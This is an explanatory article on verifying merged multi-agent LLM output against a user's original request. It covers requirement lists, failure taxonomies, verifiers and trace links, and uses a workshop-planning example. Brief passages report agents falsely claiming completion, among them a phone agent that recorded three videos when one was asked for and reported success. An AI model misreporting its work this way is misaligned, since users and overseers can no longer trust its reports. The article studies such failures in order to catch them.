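# Checking merged agent work against the user's original request

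## How finished subtasks can add up to an unmet request

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as web search or a code editor. It takes an action, receives the result and picks the next action, until it stops. A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into subtasks and gives each to another agent, called a subagent. It then combines the subagents' outputs into a single deliverable, the merged result. The harness is the software around the models that gives them their tools, instructions and stopping rules.

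Developers divide work among agents because a single agent copes badly with a large task that demands many different skills. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to conflicts over prompt design, over objectives, and over the limited text a model can take in at once. They also warn that in a divided task, one local error, such as an invented fact or a message sent to the wrong agent, can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find. A divided task can also fail when every subagent completes its part correctly, because the combined result may still not be what the user asked for.

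### From the request to the merged result

In an invented example, a user asks an AI system to plan a two-day workshop for 12 people, with venue, hotel and catering, for under €9,000 in total. Two participants are vegetarians. The hotel must be within 15 minutes' walk of the venue, the system must not book anything yet, and the plan must fit on one page. The original request is the user's own words, before any agent has summarised or divided them.

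Suppose an orchestrator starts three subagents. One finds a venue for €2,800, another a hotel for €4,600, and the third a caterer for €1,900. Each reports that its choice is "within budget". The orchestrator combines the results and announces that the plan is ready, without checking whether the €9,300 total fits the user's budget.

All three reports may be true, because a subagent can check its work only against what it has received, which is often very little. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents on Claude models, a subagent normally starts with only its own standing instructions, its tool definitions, any project-wide instruction file and one prompt that the orchestrator writes. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the results of the orchestrator's earlier work. (The exception is a fork, a subagent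 that starts from a copy of the conversation so far.) The handoff, meaning the passing of work and instructions from one agent to another, is therefore essentially one piece of text. If that text is "find rooms for 12 people, budget €9,000", the hotel subagent can correctly report that €4,600 is within budget.

Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, without the searches and tool results behind it, and may summarise even that message in its answer to the user. A caterer's note that vegetarian meals cost extra could be lost this way even if every agent completed its own subtask correctly.

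Some developers also tell subagents to stop as soon as they can. The prompts of *Orchestra-o1* (2026), a system for tasks that mix text, images and other media, require subtasks in the same round to be independent of each other. A subagent must use its "finish" command immediately once it has completed its task, and must finish with the best result it has when five or fewer steps remain. These rules are sensible for saving time and money, and they work for the venue, hotel and catering as separate tasks, but not for a total budget, because the amount available for the hotel depends on the prices of the venue and the catering. A condition that can be judged only on the merged result is a whole-result requirement. Examples are "under €9,000 in total", "one page" and the 15-minute walk, which can be measured only between two addresses that come from different subagents.

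The orchestrator, which divides the request among subagents, usually also decides when the request is complete. In Codex, the coding tool that OpenAI's *Subagents* documents, the main agent waits for all the results it requested and then returns one consolidated response. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) similarly arranges tasks in a tree, where a parent task combines its children's results once they have all finished, and the combined result at the top goes straight to the user as the final answer. *AOrchestra* (2026) makes the orchestrator's authority explicit. Its orchestrator can work on the environment itself, delegate to a subagent, or choose "Finish", which ends the run. In Codex and *HTN-Orchestrate*, merging starts once the subagents have stopped, so three subagents' results would be merged whether they came to €8,900 or €9,300.

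### How often separate parts break a shared limit

Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, measured a failure similar to the workshop's in travel planning. They combined three existing programs that were each sound on their own, an itinerary planner, a budget planner that chooses flights and lodging, and a packing system. The itinerary's paid attractions and the budget planner's bookings share one budget. Because prices were uncertain, a plan counted as within budget only if it had at least a 90 percent chance of staying there. The researchers ran the programs one after another on requests that had a budget and a feasible plan, and 20.7 percent of the resulting plans broke a shared limit. The median overshoot was 5 percent of the budget, close to the workshop's 3.3 percent.

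Using a strong language model did not fix this. Dev and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the same capabilities as tools, together with the 90 percent rule, and the agents released plans over the money limit in 15 to 30 percent of cases. Each was a single agent calling ordinary programs, so the figure does not come from a team of language-model subagents. Most of these plans missed narrowly, with a 10 or 11 percent chance of overspending where the rule allowed 10.

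The budgets in the experiment were also mostly tight, set close to the price of the cheapest feasible trip. When Dev and colleagues weighted their results by the budgets that people had chosen in an earlier user study, the failure rate of the programs run in sequence fell to 5.2 percent. Failures are less likely when the budget is generous, but the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is. In the experiment, whether the limit mattered depended on prices for the particular trip and hardly at all on the type of request. For the workshop, too, somebody has to add up the prices to find out whether "under €9,000" is a tight limit.

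### Four points at which a requirement can disappear

Four different sequences of events can produce the same page with the €9,300 plan, so a reader can't tell from the page alone what went wrong. Each sequence needs a different remedy.

The orchestrator may never have listed the requirement. If it goes straight from the request to "venue, hotel, catering", it has made a subtask of each noun and left out the conditions. "Nothing booked yet" and "one page" are especially easy to miss because they belong to none of those nouns. The orchestrator can prevent this by writing a requirement list, which sets out the separate, checkable conditions in the original request, before any work starts. A condition that it can match to the user's words is an explicit requirement. Users also have implicit requirements, which they expect but do not state, such as a hotel with rooms free on the right dates.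 A list drawn only from the user's words will miss those.

A requirement can also be on the list but get lost or weakened on the way to a subagent. "Within 15 minutes' walk" becomes "near the venue" in the hotel subagent's prompt. "Under €9,000 in total" becomes "budget €9,000", and without the words "in total", three subagents can each truthfully report staying within budget and leave the false impression that the combined cost does too. When a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace it with a shorter version so that the agent can continue, a step known as compaction, and the shorter version may omit a condition. Over a long run, an agent can also depart gradually from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift. The remedy is to restate the requirements at every handoff, as close as possible to the user's own words, and to keep a copy where compaction cannot alter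 it.

Even when the list is complete and every prompt quotes it accurately, a requirement can still have no agent responsible for meeting it. All three subagents receive the words "under €9,000 in total", but none has all three prices, so none can add up the total, and the orchestrator treats the budget as the subagents' job. A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and the subtask or output meant to satisfy it. Recording these links makes a requirement without one easy to spot while there is still time to act. The link for the total has to lead to the orchestrator, because only it receives all three prices.

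Finally, an agent may have had the requirement and the job of checking it, and signed it off wrongly. A sign-off is a recorded verdict, with evidence, that one requirement is met or not met. An orchestrator gets this wrong if it accepts three reports of "within budget" as evidence that the total is within budget. The costs add up to 9,300 (2,800 + 4,600 + 1,900), which is more than 9,000, so the verdict should be "not met". Checking the merged result against each item on the list would catch the error. A completion gate, a step that stops an agent from finishing until it has checked its own work again, can force that check. Alternatively, an independent reviewer, a separate model that checks the work in a fresh context before it is accepted, can do it. Either is worth considering because agents do falsely report completion, at rates that researchers have measured.

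None of these remedies can replace the others. A careful reviewer will still approve the €9,300 plan if the list they work from omits the total, and even a perfect list doesn't help if the orchestrator merges the results without checking them against it.

### The MAST taxonomy

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from a study of systems built on large language models (LLMs), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The study introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers worked with human experts on the logs of 150 runs to define 14 failure modes, and the annotated collection eventually grew to 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks.

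MAST sorts the modes into three categories. One covers flaws in the design of the system, such as agents that disobey the task specification or repeat steps. Another covers misalignment between agents, for example when an agent withholds information, ignores what another agent has supplied or fails to ask for clarification. The remaining category is task verification, and its modes bear most directly on the workshop:

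| MAST mode | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | A run ends before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents leave out some or all of the checking of the outcome | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check, but the check fails to validate what matters | 9.1% |

Together that makes 23.5 percent. An orchestrator that never added up the three prices would fall under incomplete verification, and one that took three reports of "within budget" as proof of the total would fall under incorrect verification. Cemri and colleagues found many verifiers to be superficial. For example, a chess program from ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the roles in a software company, passed review because the code compiled, though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.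 In a case study, they changed ChatDev's design while keeping the same model, and its success rate on programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent, though most tasks still failed.

The percentages are dated, because the models in those runs are several generations old. The shares also changed between revisions of the paper, which is why *Maat* (2026) leaves them out, though it maps several MAST modes onto automatic checks at handoffs. The list of modes is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sets out 65 types of failure drawn from published research and from problems recorded on GitHub, and 63 percent of the GitHub cases fell into types with no MAST counterpart. However, all 14 MAST modes fit into the newer scheme, and the paper credits MAST with finer distinctions in coordination between agents, which is the part that matters here. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous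 Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, still use all 14 modes, giving them to a language model as a checklist for diagnosing failed runs.

### What premature termination covers

Later work has analysed premature termination in more detail than any other MAST failure mode. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records an obvious case, in which the model qwen3.7-max was given a research task with several stages and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It reported that it had completed "Stage A (Ideation)" and was ready for its next instruction. It had completed that stage, but the task scored zero because it had written no experiment code.

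*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) turns the idea into a test by calling termination premature if the agent's last output does not meet the required end conditions. It counts continuing after the final answer as a separate failure. The test works only if someone has written down the end conditions. The workshop plan would pass if they left out "under €9,000 in total".

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a failure taxonomy for teams whose members hold private information, describes another variant called "filing with a request outstanding". It lists MAST's premature termination as the nearest match. In the workshop example, this would happen if the orchestrator delivered the plan before getting an answer to its question about vegetarian meals.

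Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, split the mode by how far the agent had got when it stopped. They took 18 customer-service tasks and spread the necessary facts and tools over six simulated specialists. The agent under test had no tools of its own and had to find out by asking who could do what, a harder position than an orchestrator's, which normally chooses its subagents. Four OpenAI models made 216 attempts between them and failed 118 times. In 94 of those failures the agent ended the run without trying to change anything in the customer's records:

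- In 12 runs the agent never approached the holder of any missing fact ("never requested").
- In 72 it approached a holder, but a fact it needed was still missing at the end ("requested but not obtained").
- In the other 10 it had every fact it needed and did not act ("obtained but not delivered").

MAST would have given all 94 the same label, though an agent that never asks and an agent that gives up after a poor answer need different fixes. Hsu and Lu are careful about assigning blame because their data cannot separate a badly put question from a wrong reply by a simulated specialist, so the 72 cases show where the runs stopped but not why.

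Under this scheme, the €9,300 plan falls under another of Hsu and Lu's labels, "delivered but incorrect", rather than premature termination, because the orchestrator asked for three prices, obtained them and delivered a page. That label applied to 19 of the 118 failures when the facts were split among six specialists, and to 23 of 36 when the agent held all the tools itself.

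## Turning the request into a list of requirements before work starts

A check on the workshop plan is only as good as the list of requirements it uses. Most research on writing such lists comes from people who grade AI answers automatically. They call the list a checklist or rubric and usually apply it to a finished answer, but they face the same task of extracting separate conditions from a user's text.

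*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a case where a list seems to have helped. An agent had to compile the database program SQLite with coverage measurement on and make it available in the shell. Without a list, the agent did much of the work but failed because it missed one blocking condition. The improved system first wrote down six conditions, including where to build the program and which source archive to leave untouched, and it passed. It also audited part of the list in every round, so we can't attribute the pass to the list alone.

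### The procedure

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Save the request word for word, in a place where no agent can edit it. Every later wording is an interpretation, and the saved text is the only way to settle an argument about it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) does this in HexaAnything, a system that applies coding agents to robot tasks, by keeping the user's raw text immutable beside a frozen working version.
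2. Split compound demands until each item has a single yes-or-no answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives a bad example: "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" A "no" leaves open which half failed.
3. Keep every quantifier, name and number. "All", "exactly" and "in total" are easy to drop in a summary, and they often decide whether the result passes.
4. State the condition that must hold at the end and leave the method open. "Search three hotel sites" is a method, and an item like that would fail an agent that found a suitable hotel on the first site.
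5. Mark each item hard or soft. A hard item must hold before anyone may call the work complete, while a soft one is a preference.
6. Attach the user's words to each item. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a model that extracts constraints from real coding sessions has to return a source quotation with each one. An item without a quotation is either a mistake or an inference, and inferred items need separate treatment.
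7. Fix the list before any agent proposes a solution. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) does this for software, so that the agent writing the program cannot shape the claims afterwards. An orchestrator that already holds a €9,300 plan could otherwise soften "under €9,000" to "about €9,000". (A formal argument for freezing the list comes up with the assignment of requirements to agents.)

A points system is an alternative to the hard and soft marks. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a program that writes rubrics automatically, gives critical items 5 points, major items 3 and minor items 1. Points are useful for ranking answers but work badly for deciding whether work is complete. If all eight workshop requirements below counted as critical, a plan that broke only the budget would score 35 out of 40, even though the user couldn't pay for it.

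### Eight requirements from one request

Applying the seven steps to the workshop request gives eight hard requirements. The last column shows what happens to each one in a poor five-item list.

| No. | Requirement | The user's words | In the poor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The plan names a venue for 12 people on both days | "two-day workshop for 12 people, with venue" | "Includes venue, hotel and catering" |
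| R2 | The plan names a hotel with room for 12 people | "for 12 people, with venue, hotel" | Same item as R1 |
| R3 | The plan names a caterer for 12 people on both days | "catering" | Same item as R1 |
| R4 | Venue, hotel and catering together cost less than €9,000 | "under €9,000 in total" | "Each cost is within the €9,000 budget" |
| R5 | The catering includes vegetarian meals for two people | "Two participants are vegetarians" | Missing |
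| R6 | The walk from the hotel to the venue takes at most 15 minutes | "within 15 minutes' walk of the venue" | "Hotel is near the venue" |
| R7 | No agent has booked anything | "Don't book anything yet" | Missing |
| R8 | The plan fits on one page | "must fit on one page" | Missing |

The poor list's other two items are "Hotel has at least four stars" and "Plan is clear and professional", and the user asked for neither. The €9,300 plan could pass all five items, because each of its three prices is below €9,000. It could pass even if it were three pages long, offered no vegetarian meals and used a venue that an agent had already booked. But a plan that met all eight real requirements would fail if its hotel had three stars.

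R5 is easy to miss because the user states it as a fact. The extraction prompt in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) excludes descriptive facts and background information, and a model that applied this rule literally would leave the vegetarians off the list.

R7 is a prohibition, so the rule about end conditions doesn't quite fit it. If an agent booked the venue and cancelled an hour later, no booking would exist at the end, but the agent would have disobeyed the user and perhaps incurred a fee. R7 therefore has to cover the whole run.

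The request also leaves open whether the group needs the hotel for one night or two. *Who Verifies the Builder?* records ambiguities as open questions so that no agent resolves them silently. The question about nights belongs next to R2, and it matters because a second night could violate R4.

### VeriCUA's extraction prompts

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a checker for agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. After the agent stops, the checker inspects the application, lists the requirements and gathers evidence on each from screenshots, files or databases. It marks each requirement met, unmet or unknown, then reports success only if every hard requirement is met and failure if any is unmet. Otherwise, the unknown requirements stay unresolved, and on a live machine the checker abstains.

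Sun and colleagues break the seventh step of the procedure by writing the list after the attempt. They do so because an instruction such as "save a note" doesn't specify where the application keeps its notes. To keep the list from drifting from the instruction, they require the instruction itself to justify every hard item. The checker may use what it learns from the application only to work out what the user's terms mean there and where to look.

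Recorded runs use one prompt, and live Android devices use a longer one. For recorded runs, the model must describe the final state, split compound demands, respect words such as "all" and "each", copy names and values exactly, and mark each item hard or soft. It may not invent process requirements, such as requiring the agent to click a particular button.

On live devices, counts are also exact, so "take one video" means exactly one new video. A file's name, content and location become separate items. But the model must not add requirements the user didn't state, such as neighbouring settings or a particular storage folder. It also must not replace "the minimum" with "0", because the program that later checks the item can look up what the minimum is.

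In one published case where the exact count mattered, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A single-call judge and a generated checking script both accepted the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store.

Across three live test environments, VeriCUA agreed with the benchmarks' official checkers on 79.5 to 90.5 percent of runs, compared with 75.9 to 82.4 percent for the generated scripts and 71.6 to 78.4 percent for the single-call judge. VeriCUA accepted 5.4 to 13.9 percent of failed runs, while the other two accepted 15.4 to 27.9 percent. It reached no decision on 18 to 30 percent of runs, which Sun and colleagues counted as "fail" verdicts.

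The advantage is less consistent on recorded runs. On the difficult part of OSReward, a set of human-labeled recordings, VeriCUA was right 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the benchmark's own single-call judge using the same model. On the full set, the two were nearly equal, at 87.2 and 87.0 percent. VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

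These results can only be attributed to the whole system, since no experiment compares lists written with and without the prompts' rules. One finding about the list itself is that VeriCUA failed to recognise successful runs more often when a task had more hard requirements.

### Veritas and checks without a reference answer

In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the check before any attempt exists, which is the order a divided task needs. The model sees only the task and the starting environment, and has no correct solution to copy. It writes a program that returns pass or fail, but the nine rules it follows are just as useful for writing a list of requirements.

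The model must infer the expected outcome from the task alone, and may not look up a solution or copy one from memory. It judges observable results and does not prescribe an implementation. Its checks must reject work that does nothing, fakes the result or stops halfway, and accept correct work in an unusual form. The model may not write a check that always passes or always fails. Each comparison must be only as strict as needed to separate correct work from wrong work. The model must always deliver the file and confirm that it loads.

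The rule about weak comparisons means the workshop's R5 check should accept two vegetarian meals under any name, without requiring the heading "Vegetarian menu". R4 keeps its exact limit because the user gave one.

Zhang and colleagues also tell the model what evidence the check will receive. If none of that evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the model must leave the requirement unchecked and not invent a substitute. A library of 19,603 domain rules covers obligations that the task doesn't state.

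They measured agreement with official verdicts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A missing verdict counted as wrong. With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on bug fixes, 0.47 on terminal tasks and 0.55 on scientific computing. The best of seven ordinary agent harnesses scored 0.73, 0.69, 0.39 and 0.47.

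These margins are small, given that two runs of plain Claude Code on the customer-service tasks differed by 0.08. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex harness did better on the three of these benchmarks the researchers could score.

Removing the nine rules had a much larger effect, lowering the score on the customer-service tasks from 0.79 to 0.25. The same harness with no additions scored 0.56. Without the rules, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Extra domain information made the checks worse when the model had no guidance on how strictly to apply it.

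Even with the rules, the checks were too strict. On the terminal tasks, they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. In one airline task, plain Claude Code wrote an overly strict check because it found no basic-economy booking with a bag in the database and concluded that the free allowance was zero. The check then rejected a correct booking with one free bag.

### How model-written lists compare with human ones

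A list can go wrong in three ways. It can omit a condition, as the poor workshop list omits R7, so bad work passes. It can include an invented condition, such as the four stars. Or it can make a real condition too strict, for example by turning "within 15 minutes' walk" into "on the same street". Invented and overly strict conditions cause good work to be rejected, or agents to spend effort on things nobody wanted. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) also separates under-specified from over-specified lists.

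Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had experts write lists for 1,147 pairs of answers, working from the instruction alone. Most of these lists had four to six items. The researchers then compared them with the output of five automatic methods:

| Method | Average items | Expert items recovered | Own items matching no expert item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
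| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval starts from broad criteria that humans wrote, which probably explains its lead. TICK's prompt, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces, allows "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain" as well as stated ones. VeriCUA's prompts forbid adding such unstated criteria.

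An item that matches no expert item may still be reasonable but inessential, so Zhang and colleagues also rated items for necessity and strictness. They gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9 percent of the models' items and 10.1 percent of the experts', and the highest strictness rating to 12.8 percent of the models' items and 7.7 percent of the experts'. Over-strict items are thus more common in model-written lists, but omissions are the bigger problem.

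Model judges choosing the better of two answers were right 46.7 to 60.4 percent of the time with their own lists of requirements and 73.4 to 85.3 percent of the time with the experts' lists. One instruction asked for code to convert every possible SQL query to another database's format. The experts' list required acknowledging that this was impossible, while the model's list called for particular software libraries and assumed that full coverage was feasible.

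These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of listing what a user stated. The researchers selected hard examples, and the experts' lists include implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. *Rubricon* provides more direct evidence. In one of its steps, a model splits the prompt into its stated requirements, marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered by the draft list, and writes items for the gaps. This step added fewer than one item on average to lists of about 24, which suggests that the drafts already covered most of what the model recognised as stated. The step also left agreement with expert lists unchanged. After two full rounds of refinement, the correlation between the rankings from generated and expert lists was only 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

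Models can still miss stated requirements in longer texts. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) compared a model's extraction with 71 requirements people drew up from informal technical specifications. The model recovered 43 (60.6 percent). It also tended to break a single transport operation into many small handling steps.

The length of a list is a poor guide to its completeness. In *ExpertLongBench* (2025), the model's checklist for a chemistry task had seven items, one more than the experts', but left out the conjugate acid and conjugate base. For a legal summary, GPT-4o added an item on "neutrality", which different readers would grade differently.

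*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lists generated by newer models could substitute for expert-written ones. For 105 health questions with expert-written lists, a model edited each answer until it passed every item on a generated list. If the generated list were a good substitute, the edited answer should also have passed many expert items that it had failed before. With lists from Opus-5, the answers gained 11 percent of those items. With lists from the two other models, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

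Editing the answers to fail every generated item had a far larger effect, making them fail 55 to 70 percent of the expert items they had passed. A failed item on a generated list is therefore a useful warning, but passing every item is weak evidence that an expert would find nothing missing.

### Length, authorship and changes to the list

Splitting requirements into small items makes grading more consistent. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) instructed models to write atomic, self-contained items and had a judge grade each one five times. The five grades agreed for 98 percent of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91 percent of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B, though the study did not test looser items for comparison.

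Every extra hard item adds another chance to reject good work. If each check wrongly fails a correct result 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, a correct plan has a 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 percent, chance of failing at least one of eight checks. With 20 checks, the chance is about 46 percent. It is sensible to stop splitting a requirement when its parts no longer make sense separately. The venue and the hotel need separate items because they can fail separately. But a venue that holds only six people is no use to this user, so "for 12 people" can stay inside R1.

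The orchestrator can write the list itself with little compute, but any condition it overlooks may then be missing from both the list and the work. A separate model requires extra calls but may detect the omission. *ReqGenX* (2026) uses a second model to check for bad splits, bundled items and missing ideas, and to return an action such as split, merge, remove or add.

Asking one model for more drafts seems less useful. VeriCUA merges two or three drafts into one list, but when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of sampled lists from 4 to 32 in the RubricBench experiments, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that lists generated by the same model are consistent, while lists from different models differ considerably. A second draft from a different model is therefore more likely to reveal a disagreement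 worth settling.

The user is the best person to settle whether the list is right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* allows an agent to draft the contract but requires a human to approve it, and the human then inspects the contract instead of the code. Tkachenko and colleagues also recommend that experts always review generated lists. Confirmation interrupts the user and delays the work, which is hard to justify for a request with one or two conditions. For the workshop, the user would have to read eight lines, and a user who had asked for no bookings would probably notice if that line were missing.

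Freezing the list should stop the agents from changing it, but the user must still be able to change it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) handles this with numbered versions, and feedback about failed checks does not create a new version. If the user lowers the budget to €8,500, the orchestrator should save that message too and write a new version of R4, leaving the other seven items unchanged.

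A message that restates only some of the requirements is harder to interpret, because it could be read as dropping the rest. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle changing specifications, had to revise four conversation histories during its preparation because of this ambiguity. If the user writes "Remember, venue and hotel under €9,000", the orchestrator should ask whether the limit still includes the catering before it changes R4. "Go ahead and book the hotel" is clearer. It lifts R7 only for the hotel, so the venue and the catering must stay unbooked.

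## Assigning requirements to agents and restating them at handoffs

Before any subagent starts, the orchestrator has to decide which agent is responsible for each of the eight workshop requirements on its list and write the instructions each subagent will work from. The list affects the work only if each requirement reaches the responsible agent in words that agent can act on.

### Trace links in both directions

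Software engineers have kept records of such responsibilities for decades. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) defines requirements traceability as the ability to follow a requirement forwards and backwards, from its origin through development to use. In a divided task, a forward link runs from a requirement to the subtask that should meet it and then to the output that does, while a backward link runs from a piece of output to the requirement that justifies it.

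Checking the links in each direction catches a different mistake. If R5 has no forward link to a subagent, no subagent is looking for vegetarian meals. Following links backward from the finished page exposes work that nobody requested. If the page has a paragraph on airport transfers that doesn't link back to any requirement, the orchestrator should cut it or ask the user about it, especially as R8 allows only one page.

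A link records only which agent is responsible for a requirement. The hotel subagent's output can be linked to R6 even if the walk takes 25 minutes and fails that requirement, and only the final check of each item can show the failure.

### An owner for each of the eight requirements

The table assigns R1 to R8. Its third column matters most, because the agent that does the work often cannot judge the result.

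| No. | Who does the work | Who can judge it, and when | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Venue for 12, both days | Venue subagent | Venue subagent, before the merge | Capacity and availability on both dates |
| R2 Hotel for 12 | Hotel subagent | Hotel subagent, before the merge | Free rooms on the right dates |
| R3 Catering for 12, both days | Catering subagent | Catering subagent, before the merge | A quote covering both days |
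| R4 Under €9,000 in total | All three subagents supply prices | Orchestrator, after the merge | The sum of the three final prices |
| R5 Two vegetarian meals | Catering subagent | Catering subagent, before the merge | A quote that includes them |
| R6 Walk of 15 minutes at most | Hotel subagent, using the venue's address | Orchestrator, after the merge | A walking route between the two final addresses |
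| R7 No bookings | Every agent | Orchestrator, throughout the run | A record of each agent's actions |
| R8 One page | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, after the merge | The page count of the final file |

Total cost, walking distance and page length apply to the whole result, so an agent needs to be responsible for them after the merge. R7 is hard to check because the orchestrator can't tell from a subagent's final message whether the subagent booked anything along the way. The harness can log actions, but it is safer to give the subagents no tool that can book anything.

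The orchestrator could try to split R4 into three local requirements, such as caps of €2,700 for the venue, €4,400 for the hotel and €1,850 for the catering. Any plan within all three caps costs at most €8,950. But the caps also rule out some good plans that the user can afford. A venue at €2,800, a hotel at €4,200 and catering at €1,900 come to €8,900, yet the venue and catering subagents would have to reject these options. Caps are useful for guiding the search, but the requirement is still the total.

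R6 requires the hotel subagent to measure from the venue's address, which it won't have if all three subagents start at once. The orchestrator can run the venue search first, which takes longer, or ask each subagent for several candidates and choose a combination that satisfies both R4 and R6. If each subagent returns only one candidate and the combination fails, the orchestrator has no others to try.

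### Recording links as the work is done

Research on software suggests that asking a model afterwards which output answers which requirement is a poor substitute for having the orchestrator record those links. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) point out that AI-written code typically comes without explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it. They tested how well GPT-5 could reconstruct such links in three Java projects, from tourism, healthcare and aerospace, where people had already recorded the correct links.

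GPT-5 found 80.9 percent of the true links on average when given a whole project and a prompt that favoured completeness, but only 17.8 percent of the links it proposed were correct. A more cautious prompt raised that share to 43.5 percent, but the model then found only half of the true links. Banerjee and colleagues also set up a debate in which one agent argued for links, another argued against them and a third decided. The debate found 71.0 percent of the true links, and 24.5 percent of the links it proposed were correct.

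Finding all the files that implement a requirement is hard. In one tourism example, six files implement a requirement that describes how a visitor leaves feedback on a site. Earlier methods first select the files whose text most resembles the requirement, so they could identify only the two with similar vocabulary. The other four implement parts of the requirement under unrelated names.

The workshop is a much easier case because it has only eight requirements and a few outputs, while the smallest of the three projects had 6,728 possible pairs of requirement and file. A large coding job split among many subagents looks more like the projects, although models newer than GPT-5 may well do better on it.

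The wording of the question also changes which links a model reports. Alturayeif and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, whether a design element "fulfills" a requirement and then whether it "directly" fulfills it. Adding "directly" raised the share of proposed links that were correct from 38 to 49 percent without losing any true links. In a longer prompt that also contained the word, the small model Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every pair, and the researchers suspect "directly" was the cause.

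The alternative is to record each link when an agent produces the output. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, called RADIANT, in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*. It turns a set of requirements into a series of engineering models, and at each stage a dedicated agent records which requirement led to which element. The main test was the control system of an autonomous underwater vehicle. For the part that governs how the vehicle switches between operating modes, the recorded links matched all 18 in an expert's reference with each of three language models.

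Those links were useful when a requirement changed. The researchers altered each of the 18 requirements in turn, in ten runs per model, and the system identified exactly the affected element every time. Six people took 35 to 62 minutes to trace the effects of one change by hand, while checking the automatic result took about a minute.

The recorded links were incomplete, however. With two of the three models, a third of the behaviour requirements had no link, because the agent linked changes of mode but not the variables, constants and states they depend on. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 73 percent of the behaviour links led to something that existed in the output. Wei and colleagues also wrote the reference themselves and did not compare their method with recovering links afterwards on the same project. There is still a strong case for recording links, because the orchestrator already has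 the information when it writes the subtasks. If the workshop's user lowers the budget, the link from R4 leads to three prices and one sum.

### What a more detailed brief can fix

A subagent that knows more about the whole task should produce a part that fits better. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how well this holds on 51 tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, a set of functions that share stored data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternate functions and a program joined them. The task descriptions came at four levels of detail, and each finished class was scored by the share of tests it passed.

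| Detail in the description | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full text with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full text without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified text | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

More detailed descriptions raised the two agents' score from 24.6 to 58.2 percent. The single agent improved about as much, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 30 points. Even with the fullest description, the two agents did little better than a single agent given only function names.

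The design made the split harder than it had to be. The single agent could see the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data, but the two agents could not. The two agents also had conflicting instructions, one to always store data as lists and the other to always use dictionaries, which look up values by name. A function that expects a dictionary fails when it receives a list, even if each function is correct on its own.

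A follow-up experiment on 50 tasks partly separated these effects. With the fullest description, letting both agents see the constructor raised their score from 59.3 to 70.8 percent, while a single agent scored 88.4 percent. Chacón Sartori attributes the remaining 17.6-point gap to working independently. The experiment can't establish that, because the two agents kept their conflicting instructions in every condition. Subagents without such instructions might score closer to a single agent. The models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind current ones, so the size of the gap may differ with newer models.

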